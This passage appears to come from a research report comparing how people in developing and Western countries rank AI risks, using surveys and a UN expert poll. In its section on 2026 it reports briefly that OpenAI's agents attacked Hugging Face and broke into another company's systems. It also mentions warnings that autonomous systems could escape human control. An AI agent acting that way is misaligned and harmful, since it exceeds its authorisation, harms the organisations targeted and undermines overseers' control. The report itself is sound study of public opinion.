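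However, Ipsos asked whether people expected this to happen, not how much they feared it, and "problems around the world" is an easy condition to meet. A trading program that crashed several stock markets would meet it, and a computer virus might too, if respondents took "rogue" to mean malicious. The question also covered no other AI risks, so it can't show whether Indonesians would rank a rogue program above or below job loss.

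### How rarely pollsters ask

The survey record is thin. As of August 2025, Ready Research's database of survey questions, *AI Public Opinion Polling*, held only 1,785 questions from 50 countries.

| Topic | Questions | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| General feelings about AI | 161 | 37 |
| Whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 124 | 37 |
| Losing one's own job to AI | 35 | 24 |
| Extinction or catastrophe | 13 | 10 |
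| Superintelligence and loss of control | 12 | 10 |
| How likely or serious people think extinction is | 5 | 2 |
| Banning superintelligence | 5 | 1 |

Ready Research sorted 856 questions by topic, and only 33 were about extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. Those 33 include a small group about concern over extinction, which covered one country. The 12 on loss of control seem to include a separate entry for each country. If so, most of the ten countries had only one reading, which isn't enough to tell whether opinion there was changing.

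The database gives the number of countries covered for each topic but doesn't name them, so some of the ten may be developing countries. Even if all ten were, more than a hundred others would be missing. The database is also one team's collection and more than a year old, so a gap in it doesn't prove that nobody has asked. But the gap fits a warning from Dreksler and colleagues. Their review draws mainly on North America and Europe, and they caution against generalising its findings to other regions.

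Large comparative studies can also omit loss of control, which wasn't among the 13 harms in the Melbourne study. The closest item was "system failure", but most people would probably take that to mean a breakdown. Nigeria's high ranking of job loss therefore can't show whether people there worry about it more than loss of control.

The International Social Survey Programme asked people in 29 countries how they felt about putting machines in charge of something dangerous. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports the 2024 data. On average, 57% of adults were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with a robot operating on them. The Philippines, a middle-income country, had the highest concern on both questions and on job loss. People in Japan and South Korea, both rich countries, were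 more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery.

Someone can refuse a driverless taxi without ever having considered that AI might escape human control, and Filipinos may also have been thinking of Manila's traffic. Still, the Philippines' place at the top would be surprising if people in poorer countries were generally at ease with handing control to machines.

Bautista and colleagues also estimate that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in these attitudes. The rest is between people in the same country. Countries can still differ substantially. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, 6% of the variation would put a typical country about 12 percentage points above or below the average. But the estimate implies that knowing someone is Filipino or Japanese helps very little in predicting that person's answer, and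 that phrases like "what Indians fear" cover a wide range of opinion.

### What the wording does

The effects of wording are easiest to see in the United States, where people have answered far more of these questions than people in developing countries have. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compares five high-quality surveys. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people take it. In Pew's latest survey, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so wording changed only the size of the gap.

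Wording matters much more for extreme risks. A later Public First poll for Politico asked people in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, the United States and France about human extinction. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the results, reports that 55% to 65% of people in each country saw the destruction of humanity by AI as almost inevitable, a substantial risk or a moderate risk. On average, only 12% chose the strongest answer, that it is almost inevitable.

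| What people said | Who was in the poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI program is likely to cause problems this year | 34 countries, before GPT-4 | 27% |
| Concerned about superintelligence or loss of control | 10 countries, to August 2025 | 62% |
| Concerned about extinction or catastrophe | 10 countries, to August 2025 | 49% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 6 Western countries, September 2026 | 12% |
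| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or the risk is substantial or moderate | 6 Western countries, September 2026 | 55–65% |

The figures for ten countries are Ready Research's averages across differently worded questions, so they are only a rough guide. Even within the Politico poll, where the same people answered the same question, an editor could truthfully report either that one person in eight expects AI to destroy humanity or that most people see at least a moderate risk of it. About 26% chose "moderate", and leaving them out would lower the average to between 29% and 39%.

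The figures in the table vary partly because some questions measured worry and others measured likelihood. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may reasonably call it unlikely and still be very worried about it. Ipsos asked about likelihood within one year, which would have lowered its figure further, since a person can be sure that AI will eventually get out of hand without expecting it that soon.

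Rankings can change in the same way. Loss of human control was among the most common fears in Public First's June poll, but Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that the public's top concerns are misinformation, job displacement and data privacy, and that fewer people worry about "more existential risks to the economy and human civilization". These results need not conflict, because losing control of AI is a broader idea than the end of civilisation and is easier to imagine happening partially, in one company or one city.

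Translation adds to the problem, because a translator could render "rogue" with a word closer to "faulty", "rebellious" or "criminal".

For these reasons, the 27% from Ipsos and the 55% to 65% from the Politico poll don't show that Westerners fear runaway AI twice as much as the rest of the world, or that fear has doubled since 2023.

### Misuse by bad actors

Of these two risks, only misuse can be compared well across countries. One of the eight concerns in the 2025 Ipsos survey for Google was that "bad actors" could use AI for harmful and illegal activities. The right-hand column shows how far misuse scored above or below each country's average for all eight concerns.

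| | Score for misuse (1–10) | Difference from the country's average |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.88 | +0.76 |
| Argentina | 7.59 | +0.72 |
| Brazil | 7.60 | +0.67 |
| France | 7.95 | +0.60 |
| Mexico | 7.55 | +0.50 |
| United States | 8.15 | +0.42 |
| Nigeria | 7.04 | +0.34 |
| South Africa | 7.39 | +0.15 |
| India | 6.69 | +0.03 |
| United Kingdom | 7.57 | −0.11 |

The six developing countries average 7.31 for misuse and the four Western ones 7.89, but people in the developing countries also gave lower scores to the other concerns. Compared with each country's own average, misuse scores 0.40 points higher in the developing countries and 0.42 points higher in the Western ones, which is practically the same. The variation within each group is much larger. Brazilians and Argentines rate misuse above their average by about as much as Germans do, while Britons don't rate it above theirs.

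The survey leans towards people who are online, but its bigger limitation here is that "harmful and illegal activities" covers fraud as well as large-scale misuse. Public First's "misuse by bad actors" is equally broad. Some Western surveys are no clearer. In Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a campaign group's survey, Australians' top concerns were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse that could do harm "at speed and scale". That wording suggests large-scale misuse but could also include mass-produced scams.

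None of these questions mentions war or surveillance. "Bad actors" makes most people think of criminals or perhaps terrorists, and someone who fears being tracked by their own police might not count the government among them. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) points to AI-enabled targeting systems already in use in the Middle East and Ukraine, and notes that AI can do serious harm while entirely under its operators' control. People who live near armed conflict might well rank military use of AI as a higher risk than people in Toronto do, but a question about "bad actors" can't show this.

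### Would people worry more if they knew more?

Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* suggests that people in middle-income countries may worry less because they don't yet know what AI could do. It draws on Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, in which people in high-income countries were more worried about AI and much more likely to have heard about it. India ranked 34th for the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI, and Indians were less worried than people in middle-income countries as a whole. In the United States, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2026 as awareness increased.

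If this is right, fear of losing control should spread to developing countries as the news does. But the American trend is weak evidence for it. AI changed enormously between 2022 and 2026, and its effects on jobs or schools could have made Americans more worried, whether or not they read more about it. The comparison between countries is also weak evidence, since awareness and concern were only loosely linked in Pew's 2025 survey.

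Low awareness of AI can reduce the share of people who report concern, even if nobody is less worried. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that around four in ten adults or more in some middle-income countries were unsure how AI would affect jobs, a far more familiar subject than losing control of AI. In a hypothetical rich country, 45% of people fear loss of control, 45% don't and 10% are unsure. In a hypothetical poorer country, the figures are 30%, 30% and 40%. The share who are afraid differs by 15 points, although people with an opinion are evenly divided in both countries. As more people in the poorer country formed a view, the share who fear loss of control and the share who don't would both rise.

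What people learn about AI probably affects their fear of it more than how much they learn. Cave reports that in almost every country Gallup polled, the heaviest users of AI were the least anxious about it. Among Americans, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used it. People mostly learn about loss of control from the news, since using a chatbot to write emails doesn't teach them about it. GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026) suggests that Americans are more exposed to news about AI and its disruptive effects because so many AI companies are based in the US. A Nigerian who uses AI every day could know it well but have heard almost nothing about the danger of losing control of it.

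Husan Chahal, an AI risk researcher at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. She added that these governments may still be concerned about catastrophic risks but give them lower priority in policy. People in those countries may therefore hear less about such risks from officials, though no survey cited here tested whether that affects what they fear.

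### After the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and warned that increasingly autonomous systems could escape meaningful human control. According to an article in Social Europe, Anthropic's chief executive then called for companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and incidents such as the Hugging Face attack made fears of losing control seem less remote.

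Every result above that covers loss of control or misuse in a developing country is older than this. Ipsos asked its rogue-AI question before March 2023 and carried out the Google survey in autumn 2025. Public First's 15-country poll was out by 16 June 2026. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) places Pew's interviews between February and June. Gallup published its results on 22 September, but interviewing people in 37 countries takes a long time, so many of the interviews were probably also done before July.

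The Politico poll did come after September's warnings. It ran on 13–15 September and surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Across those countries, between 45% and 51% wanted to pause development of more powerful AI, and between 31% and 40% wanted it to continue. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also came after the warnings.

High concern in September doesn't show that the incidents caused it. Americans had been growing more worried for years, and Pew had already found 52% mainly concerned before the attack on Hugging Face. To separate the effect of the incidents from that trend, a pollster would need to have asked the same question shortly before and shortly after them. Even then, respondents in mid-September could have been reacting to Coxon's resignation a week earlier rather than to the attack.

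The news may not have had the same effect everywhere. Chinese officials presented the Anthropic proposal as a US-led attempt to contain their country's AI industry, and people who heard about it that way might worry more about American power than about AI itself. Edward Lim, who runs a start-up accelerator's operations in Vietnam, told Cave that concern seemed to be growing in Singapore as news of rogue agents spread. In Vietnam, where workers can still compete with AI agents on cost, he saw mostly excitement. This is one businessman's impression, but it suggests that people who hear about rogue agents may judge them partly by whether AI already threatens their livelihoods.

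## What do people name when they answer in their own words?

When AI users describe their worries in their own words, they most often mention wrong answers, lost jobs and a loss of personal autonomy, in both richer and poorer regions. Few mention losing control of advanced AI. Several risks rank near the bottom in both these answers and the ranked lists, but job loss and unreliable AI rank much higher in these answers.

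Open answers are a useful check because people name the risks themselves. When pollsters provide a list, people may give a high score to a risk they would never have thought of. Researchers still make choices with open answers, but only when they sort the replies.

### Before chatbots

Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out (*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, 2021). They asked what feelings or emotions the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, and deliberately didn't define it. Coders gave each reply one or more of 92 codes, and the researchers combined the most common codes into four groups.

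| % whose reply fell into each group, 2019 | Worrying | Exciting | Useful | Futuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33 | 14 | 9 | 21 |
| Australia | 31 | 17 | 9 | 22 |
| France | 31 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| United States | 30 | 15 | 7 | 19 |
| Brazil | 21 | 23 | 14 | 34 |
| South Korea | 14 | 6 | 19 | 38 |
| Nigeria | 11 | 25 | 11 | 19 |
| India | 9 | 36 | 18 | 24 |

About three in ten people in the Western countries expressed some worry, compared with one in ten in Nigeria and India. The low South Korean figure again suggests income isn't the whole explanation. The researchers also warn that respondents on Indian panels are known for giving socially desirable answers, which could make Indians look more positive than they are. The Nigerian and Indian samples were young, online and mostly male.

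Some replies name particular fears rather than the moods shown in the table. One Nigerian mentioned a popular app that "undresses people", an early form of deepfake abuse. An Indian thought of unemployment. One Brazilian blamed the Boeing 737 Max crashes on aircraft "that made decisions on their own", and another feared that an AI would "become too autonomous and turn against us". So at least a few people in developing countries thought of runaway machines without a pollster suggesting it. The researchers chose these replies as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each fear was.

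In August 2021 the same team put an open question about AI and privacy to 10,011 people in ten countries, including Kenya, the Philippines and Brazil. Because the question named the subject, it can't show how privacy ranks against other worries. But respondents decided for themselves what the threat was, and Kelley, Cornejo and colleagues (2023), in *There will be less privacy, of course*, found the same four themes in every country:

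- hackers or others could misuse the large amounts of data that AI needs;
- the data is very personal and could help companies manipulate people;
- companies collect it without meaningful consent;
- AI makes surveillance easier, including by governments.

The last theme helps fill a gap in the ranked lists, whose questions about "bad actors" may not capture people's fear of their own government. When the subject was privacy, some people in each of the ten countries mentioned surveillance or government use unprompted.

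The same survey included a fixed list of eleven areas of life. Respondents most often expected AI to worsen job availability (51%), followed by privacy (49%).

### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

By far the largest set of open answers comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

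The AI interviewer had a set list of questions and based its follow-ups on people's answers. It first asked what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", then whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. It asked only later whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude sorted the answers into categories, and one interview could fall under several. People raised 2.3 concerns on average, and 11% raised none.

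| Concern | % of interviews |
|---|---|
| Unreliability, such as invented facts | 26.7 |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3 |
| Loss of human autonomy and agency | 21.9 |
| Weaker thinking skills | 16.3 |
| Gaps in law and accountability | 14.7 |
| Misinformation, including deepfakes | 13.6 |
| Surveillance and privacy | 13.1 |
| Malicious use | 13.0 |
| Loss of meaning or creative work | 11.7 |
| AI being too restricted | 11.7 |
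| Isolation and dependence on AI | 11.2 |
| AI flattering or agreeing too readily | 10.8 |
| Existential risk | 6.7 |

Two of these concerns, AI that refuses too much and AI that agrees too much, don't appear on the Melbourne study's list of 13 harms. Each came up more often than existential risk, a category that includes human extinction and AI becoming uncontrollable.

How low loss of control ranks depends partly on how Anthropic defined its categories. "Autonomy and agency" covers people becoming passive and employers forcing AI on staff, but also AI making decisions without oversight, which some researchers would count as an early stage of losing control. Adding the whole category to existential risk would give a total of up to 29%, so the true share of people worried about loss of control is somewhere between a few per cent and 29%. "Malicious use" is just as broad, covering everything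 from scams to biological weapons, so its share of interviews shows only that at most 13% raised scams.

How answers are sorted can change the results substantially. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted the harms people discussed anywhere in the interview, and the share mentioning unreliability was 37% instead of 27%. Human coders can also disagree. A researcher on Kelley's team checked a tenth of the replies about privacy and disagreed with at least one code in 12% of those checked.

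The order of the questions probably matters too. Someone who has just described wanting AI to take over their paperwork is more likely to think next of AI getting the paperwork wrong than of AI in a war. The Indian news site ThePrint also points out that respondents were criticising an AI product while talking to it. Politeness may have held some of them back, though many still complained about mistakes.

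### Richer and poorer regions

Anthropic reports that unreliability, the economy and autonomy are the most common concerns in nearly every region. Regions differ more in how many people raised any concern at all.

| Region | Interviews (approx.) | Raised jobs or the economy (%) | Raised no concern (%) | Raised jobs or the economy, among people with any concern (%) | Not positive about AI on balance (%) |
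|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 18.2 | 18 | 22 | 24.2 |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 21.5 | 17 | 26 | 30.8 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 18.5 | – | – | 26.3 |
| North America | 23,000 | 24.6 | 8 | 27 | 34.5 |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 22.5 | 9 | 25 | 35.6 |

Daniel Björkegren, writing for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, overstates the interview results when he says people in low- and middle-income countries were "much less concerned" about AI displacing jobs. South Asians raised jobs only one percentage point less often than Western Europeans, and the largest gap in the table is about six points. Some of the difference comes from people who had no concerns. Among people who had concerns, South Asians raised jobs about as often as North Americans and slightly more often than Western Europeans. Sub-Saharan Africans still raised jobs less often,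 at 22% compared with 27% in North America.

Exposure to AI may explain some of the remaining variation. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports more worry about displacement among people whose work is more exposed to AI, who are early in their careers, or whose work AI had sped up most. Losing a job to AI may seem abstract where AI has not yet visibly entered daily work.

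Other concerns vary more by region. Gaps in law and accountability came up in 18% of North American interviews, compared with 15% worldwide, and surveillance and privacy came up in 17% of Western European interviews, compared with 13% worldwide. People in Africa, Latin America and South and Southeast Asia raised most concerns less often, and tended to focus on unreliability and jobs. According to Anthropic, governance, misinformation, loss of meaning and existential risk received relatively less attention in these regions.

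Westerners seem to raise existential risk more often than people in poorer regions do, but it isn't a leading concern for them either. Anthropic describes this regional pattern without giving percentages, though the share of all interviewees who raised existential risk limits how large the difference can be. About half of the interviews came from North America, Western Europe and Oceania. Even if everyone who raised existential risk lived in those regions, the share there would be no more than about 14%, well below the share who raised jobs.

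The regional levels also call for caution because people who write more in an open interview have more chances to mention a concern. If people in Lagos gave shorter answers than people in Toronto, perhaps because they were paying for mobile data, every concern would look less common in Lagos. Like the habit of agreeing, this difference in length should distort the level of each concern more than the order of concerns.

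### Who uses AI in poor countries

Everyone Anthropic interviewed had chosen to use Claude, and such people are unusual in poor countries. Björkegren argues that early users there are mostly the better-off, based on two patterns in country averages. Where fewer people use AI, a larger share of Claude users use it for programming. Users in countries with less education on average also send requests that AI completes more successfully. Both patterns make sense if the users are mainly wealthy professionals who work in English or another major language.

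The poorest people in the same countries may depend on a risky harvest, have only a basic phone and speak a language that AI handles badly. Björkegren describes some exceptions, including teachers in Sierra Leone who used a custom chatbot more often than web search. He wants AI companies to publish usage by phone type, language and rural or urban location, which would show whether poor people are using AI and what for. Without those figures, nobody can say how many of the roughly 2,000 interviews from sub-Saharan Africa were with poor people.

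Even in large middle-income countries, AI users have been a minority. An older survey, CNTI's *Broad Optimism for the Future*, found that between 18% and 27% of people in Brazil and South Africa had tried generative AI in the previous year, compared with 32% of Americans and 41% of Australians. About a quarter of Brazilians and South Africans didn't know what generative AI was. Use has surely grown since then, but Claude's users are still only some of the people who use AI.

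Brazil shows how misleading a sample of Claude users might be. Latin Americans were among the most positive people in the Anthropic interviews, but in Pew Research Center's national sample, Brazilians were among the most concerned of the publics surveyed. Some of this gap could come from the other Latin American countries in the interviews or from differences in the questions, but the simplest explanation is that Brazilians who choose to use Claude like AI more than other Brazilians do.

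Sampling users also affects which risks come up. People who use a chatbot every day know how often it gets things wrong, which helps explain why unreliability ranks first. The people most exposed to the harms Orembo describes, such as losing access to credit or welfare, are probably the least likely to be interviewed by Claude.

### Young people in Africa and South Asia

A smaller survey comes somewhat closer to covering the countries that polls usually miss. The charity Restless Development ran it with Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge between 4 and 22 March 2026. According to the charity's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,864 young people responded, mainly from Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia, Zimbabwe and Britain.

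These respondents aren't typical of their countries either. Most lived in cities and had finished high school or university, and about two-thirds used AI daily. In Pew's 2025 survey, by contrast, half of Kenyan adults had heard nothing about AI. The national samples are also small, averaging fewer than 170 people.

Their hopes centred on learning. Stuff reports that nearly 80% expected AI to improve education, and only 14% were already earning money directly from AI tools. Among people who used AI daily, the biggest concerns were who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Misinformation and AI's environmental impact were also prominent concerns. According to Restless Development's *Youth AI Survey 2026 Launch Webinar Event Overview* (2026), the researchers said at the launch that young people worried more about online safety and misinformation than about education and employment,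 where they were optimistic.

This order seems to come partly from respondents rating issues the researchers had named, since the organisers report, for example, that 68% of young British women were "strongly concerned" about data ownership. That may explain why the results seem to conflict with the Anthropic interviews, where mainly Westerners worried about who owns and controls AI. Young Africans and South Asians may care about company power when a questionnaire mentions it, but think first of mistakes and jobs when unprompted. This is only a guess, because the people in the two samples also differ in age and in the AI tools they use.

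In Restless Development's youth survey, daily users were the most concerned about AI's risks. The organization's explanation is that frequent use exposes people to problems and warnings they would otherwise miss. But in almost every country Gallup polled, the heaviest users were the least anxious. Both findings could be right, since Gallup measured how people feel about AI in general and the youth survey measured concern about particular issues. For example, a student might enjoy using a chatbot every day while becoming more suspicious of the company that runs it.

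In their written comments, some respondents called AI tools "Americanised" and feared that their languages would lose ground, a worry that most lists leave out. A student in Zimbabwe complained that developers train AI on major languages, "unlike Shona", which about 14 million people speak. A Ugandan said that AI barely knows the spelling and grammar of Luganda and makes more mistakes about her world as a result. In Anthropic's scheme, her complaint would probably count as unreliability, along with a Canadian lawyer's complaint about invented court cases. The leading concern could therefore be the same in Uganda and Canada even though the underlying problems differ.

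### How the open answers compare with the lists

The Melbourne study and the Anthropic interviews overlap enough for a rough comparison.

| Harm | Rank on the Melbourne study's list of 13 | % of Claude users who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks | 1st | under 13.0 (part of malicious use) |
| Misinformation | joint 3rd | 13.6 |
| Loss of privacy | joint 3rd | 13.1 |
| Deskilling or weaker thinking | joint 3rd | 16.3 |
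| Job loss | 7th | 22.3 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable output | 10th | 26.7 |
| Environmental impact | 12th | 4 |
| Bias | 13th | 5 |

Bias and environmental impact are near the bottom of both rankings. The rankings differ more near the top, and the harm that Claude users raised most often is only tenth on the Melbourne list. Some of the difference must come from the samples, because the Melbourne team also surveyed people who rarely use AI. The form of the question probably matters too, since nearly everyone will agree that cyberattacks are worrying, but fewer people will think of them unprompted.

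For developing countries, the open answers support two results from the lists. Misinformation doesn't stand out as a concern in poorer regions, which fits the low scores Nigerians and Indians gave to harmful content. Job loss ranks near the top in these regions, as it did in Nigeria on the Melbourne list, but it also ranks near the top in the West. Neither result supports the claim that concern about everyday harms distinguishes developing countries from the West.

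Far fewer people bring up loss of control themselves than say they are concerned about it when asked. In Ready Research's collection of polls from ten countries, an average of 62% of people were concerned about superintelligence or loss of control when a pollster asked. Only 6.7% of the Claude users interviewed raised existential risk themselves. Those interviews took place seven months before the attack on Hugging Face, and people who have since read about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems might now think of loss of control sooner.

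## How do AI experts outside the West rank the risks?

AI experts outside the West rank the risks in almost the same order as Western experts. They are somewhat more worried about most risks, including loss of control, but both groups rank loss of control near the bottom.

Few people mention loss of control over AI in open-ended answers, perhaps because many have never heard of it. Experts know about it, so if specialists in Nairobi and São Paulo also rank it low, unfamiliarity can't explain their ranking. Experts can also rate risks that most public surveys leave out, such as AI in war, state surveillance and the concentration of ownership.

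The main evidence is the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, a poll that the office of the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy ran for the UN advisory body. The UN described it as the most comprehensive global exercise of its kind up to then.

### Who took part

Between 13 and 25 May 2024, 348 experts from 68 countries completed the poll. UN staff drew up the invitation list from their own contacts and the advisory body's, including people who had joined its expert sessions on subjects such as health, children and security. While the poll was open, they invited more people through referrals and regional networks, particularly from regions often neglected in discussions of AI risk.

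Of the 348 experts, 175 were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), and 173 were from other countries. Women made up 45% of each group, and about three-quarters of each reported expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI. Far fewer had trained or developed AI systems (34% of the WEOG experts and 39% of the others). These are mostly policy experts, so their answers may differ from those of business leaders or AI researchers.

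UN staff asked experts how concerned they were, from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), that each of 14 harms would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. This is a narrower question than how bad each harm is. An expert who considers biased hiring software very harmful, but expects it to stay about as common as it is now, could reasonably give it a low score. An expert who expects humanity to lose control of AI in 2035 could reasonably score that risk low too, because the question covers only the next 18 months.

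### The same order, with small changes

| Harm | WEOG average | Other experts' average | WEOG rank | Other experts' rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as misinformation and impersonation | 4.28 | 4.13 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 4.06 | 4.14 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.20 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
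| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Use by states that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 3.80 | 3.85 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Discrimination, particularly against marginalised communities | 3.79 | 3.98 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Human rights violations | 3.70 | 3.86 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 3.54 | 3.83 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
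| Inaccurate output in critical fields, such as medicine | 3.53 | 3.88 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Environmental harm | 3.51 | 3.57 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 3.49 | 3.62 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Harm to labour, such as unemployment | 3.36 | 3.54 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 3.04 | 2.98 | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 2.95 | 3.28 | 14 | 13 | 1 |

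Both groups rank the same four harms highest, the same five in the middle and the same five lowest. Their rankings differ only in the order of harms within those sets.

Statisticians often measure this kind of agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The calculation uses only the ranks:

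1. Rank the harms within each group by average score.
2. For each harm, subtract one rank from the other. Inaccurate output in critical fields is ninth for WEOG experts and sixth for the others, a difference of three.
3. Square each difference, so that moves up and down both count as positive and large moves count for more. Here, three becomes nine.
4. Add up the squares. The 14 numbers in the last column come to 32.
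5. Put the total into the formula, where *n* is the number of harms:

*ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 32) ÷ (14 × 195) ≈ 0.93*

Two random rankings would have a correlation above 0.5 less than one time in twenty, so 0.93 is very high. The exact figure matters little, though, because many neighbouring scores are almost equal. Among WEOG experts, only 0.05 points separate eighth place from eleventh. The correlation comes mostly from the two groups' agreement on which band each harm belongs in. It would still be 0.78 if they had ranked the harms within each band in exactly opposite orders.

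Experts in the non-WEOG group rank armed conflict first and unequal ownership of AI second, contrary to the expectation that people from poorer countries put everyday harms first. Harm to labour is twelfth in both expert groups, although job loss came first or joint first among Nigerians in the Melbourne study. The 18-month window may explain some of that difference.

### Where the levels differ

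Experts outside WEOG scored 12 of the 14 harms higher than WEOG experts did, and their scores averaged 0.13 points higher across all 14. The largest gaps were on inaccurate output in critical fields (3.88 against 3.53), unintended autonomous actions (3.28 against 2.95) and corporate use that harms customers (3.83 against 3.54).

The UN published no margins of error, but it did publish how many experts chose each point on the scale, which is enough to estimate them roughly. If the two groups were random samples of experts, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 0.2 or 0.25, depending on the harm. Only those three largest gaps are clearly bigger than that. Across 14 comparisons, chance might produce nearly one such gap. Three are harder to attribute to chance, but any one of them is weak evidence on its own.

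AI tools may work less well for people and languages their developers rarely tested, which could explain the gap on inaccurate output. The UN's example for this item was misdiagnosis by medical AI, which is similar to the failed medical translation tool that Orembo describes. But the published ratings don't show why experts chose their scores, and the explanation fits some regions better than others, since the item ranks fifth in Asia-Pacific and only tenth in Latin America.

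Gender makes more difference than region. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, by an average of 0.35 points, with gaps of 0.63 on human rights and 0.60 on discrimination. The regional gap is larger than the gender gap only for armed conflict, harm to labour and loss of control. Men and women also agree slightly less on the order of the harms than the two regional groups do, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. Both regional groups have the same share of women, so gender can't explain the gaps between them. The United Nations advisory body cited variation by region and gender when it argued for inclusive representation, and its figures support that argument more strongly for gender.

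### Loss of control

Non-WEOG experts ranked "unintended autonomous actions by AI systems" second to last, and WEOG experts ranked it last. This is the item that covers loss of control. Its examples are deceptive behaviour and loss of human control over autonomous agents, and it excludes autonomous weapons.

Experts outside the West seem to worry about it more, and their tendency to give higher scores overall explains only part of the difference. WEOG experts scored it 0.70 below their own average for the 14 harms, while the others scored it 0.50 below theirs.

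The non-WEOG group was slightly less concerned than the WEOG group about the adjacent item, "unintended multi-agent interactions", which covers AI systems that together do something nobody planned, such as trading programs that crash a market or learn to collude. Many safety researchers would see that as a related loss of control. Averaging the two items gives 3.00 for WEOG experts and 3.13 for the others, a gap no bigger than the one for AI harms in general. So the evidence that experts outside the West are especially concerned about loss of control comes from a single item.

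The experts also disagreed more than the averages show. Unintended autonomous actions ranked near the bottom of the list, but across the whole sample 42% were concerned or very concerned about them, while 32% were only slightly concerned or not concerned at all. For damage to information integrity, the figures were 78% and 6%.

Timing probably also held the scores down. In May 2024, AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves were still mostly a prospect, though one in six of the respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms named agentic systems as likely to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on AI risk. The 18-month window ended in November 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so that attack doesn't show that experts who expected little trouble within the window were wrong. Experts could well answer the same question differently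 now that agents are in wide use.

### Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific

Treating everyone outside WEOG as one group hides some real differences. The table gives each region's average score, with the rank in brackets.

| Harm | Africa (67 experts) | Latin America and the Caribbean (30) | Asia-Pacific (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information integrity | 4.23 (4th) | 4.03 (6th) | 4.13 (1st) |
| Control and ownership of AI | 4.29 (2nd) | 4.20 (joint 2nd) | 4.02 (2nd) |
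| Armed conflict | 4.45 (1st) | 4.43 (1st) | 3.93 (4th) |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 4.12 (5th) | 4.20 (joint 2nd) | 3.95 (3rd) |
| State use that harms individuals | 4.10 (6th) | 4.00 (7th) | 3.57 (9th) |
| Discrimination | 4.24 (3rd) | 4.17 (4th) | 3.74 (7th) |
| Human rights violations | 4.08 (7th) | 4.10 (5th) | 3.51 (10th) |
| Corporate use that harms customers | 3.94 (9th) | 3.90 (9th) | 3.77 (6th) |
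| Inaccurate output in critical fields | 4.03 (8th) | 3.71 (10th) | 3.87 (5th) |
| Environmental harm | 3.87 (10th) | 3.62 (11th) | 3.23 (13th) |
| Intellectual property | 3.75 (11th) | 3.23 (13th) | 3.69 (8th) |
| Harm to labour | 3.58 (12th) | 3.96 (8th) | 3.37 (11th) |
| Interactions among AI systems | 3.02 (14th) | 2.93 (14th) | 3.00 (14th) |
| Autonomous actions and loss of control | 3.32 (13th) | 3.33 (12th) | 3.31 (12th) |
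| Average of all 14 | 3.93 | 3.84 | 3.65 |

The remaining 13 experts came from the UN's Eastern European group. They rated loss of control at 2.85, lower than WEOG experts did, but 13 people are too few to support conclusions about a region.

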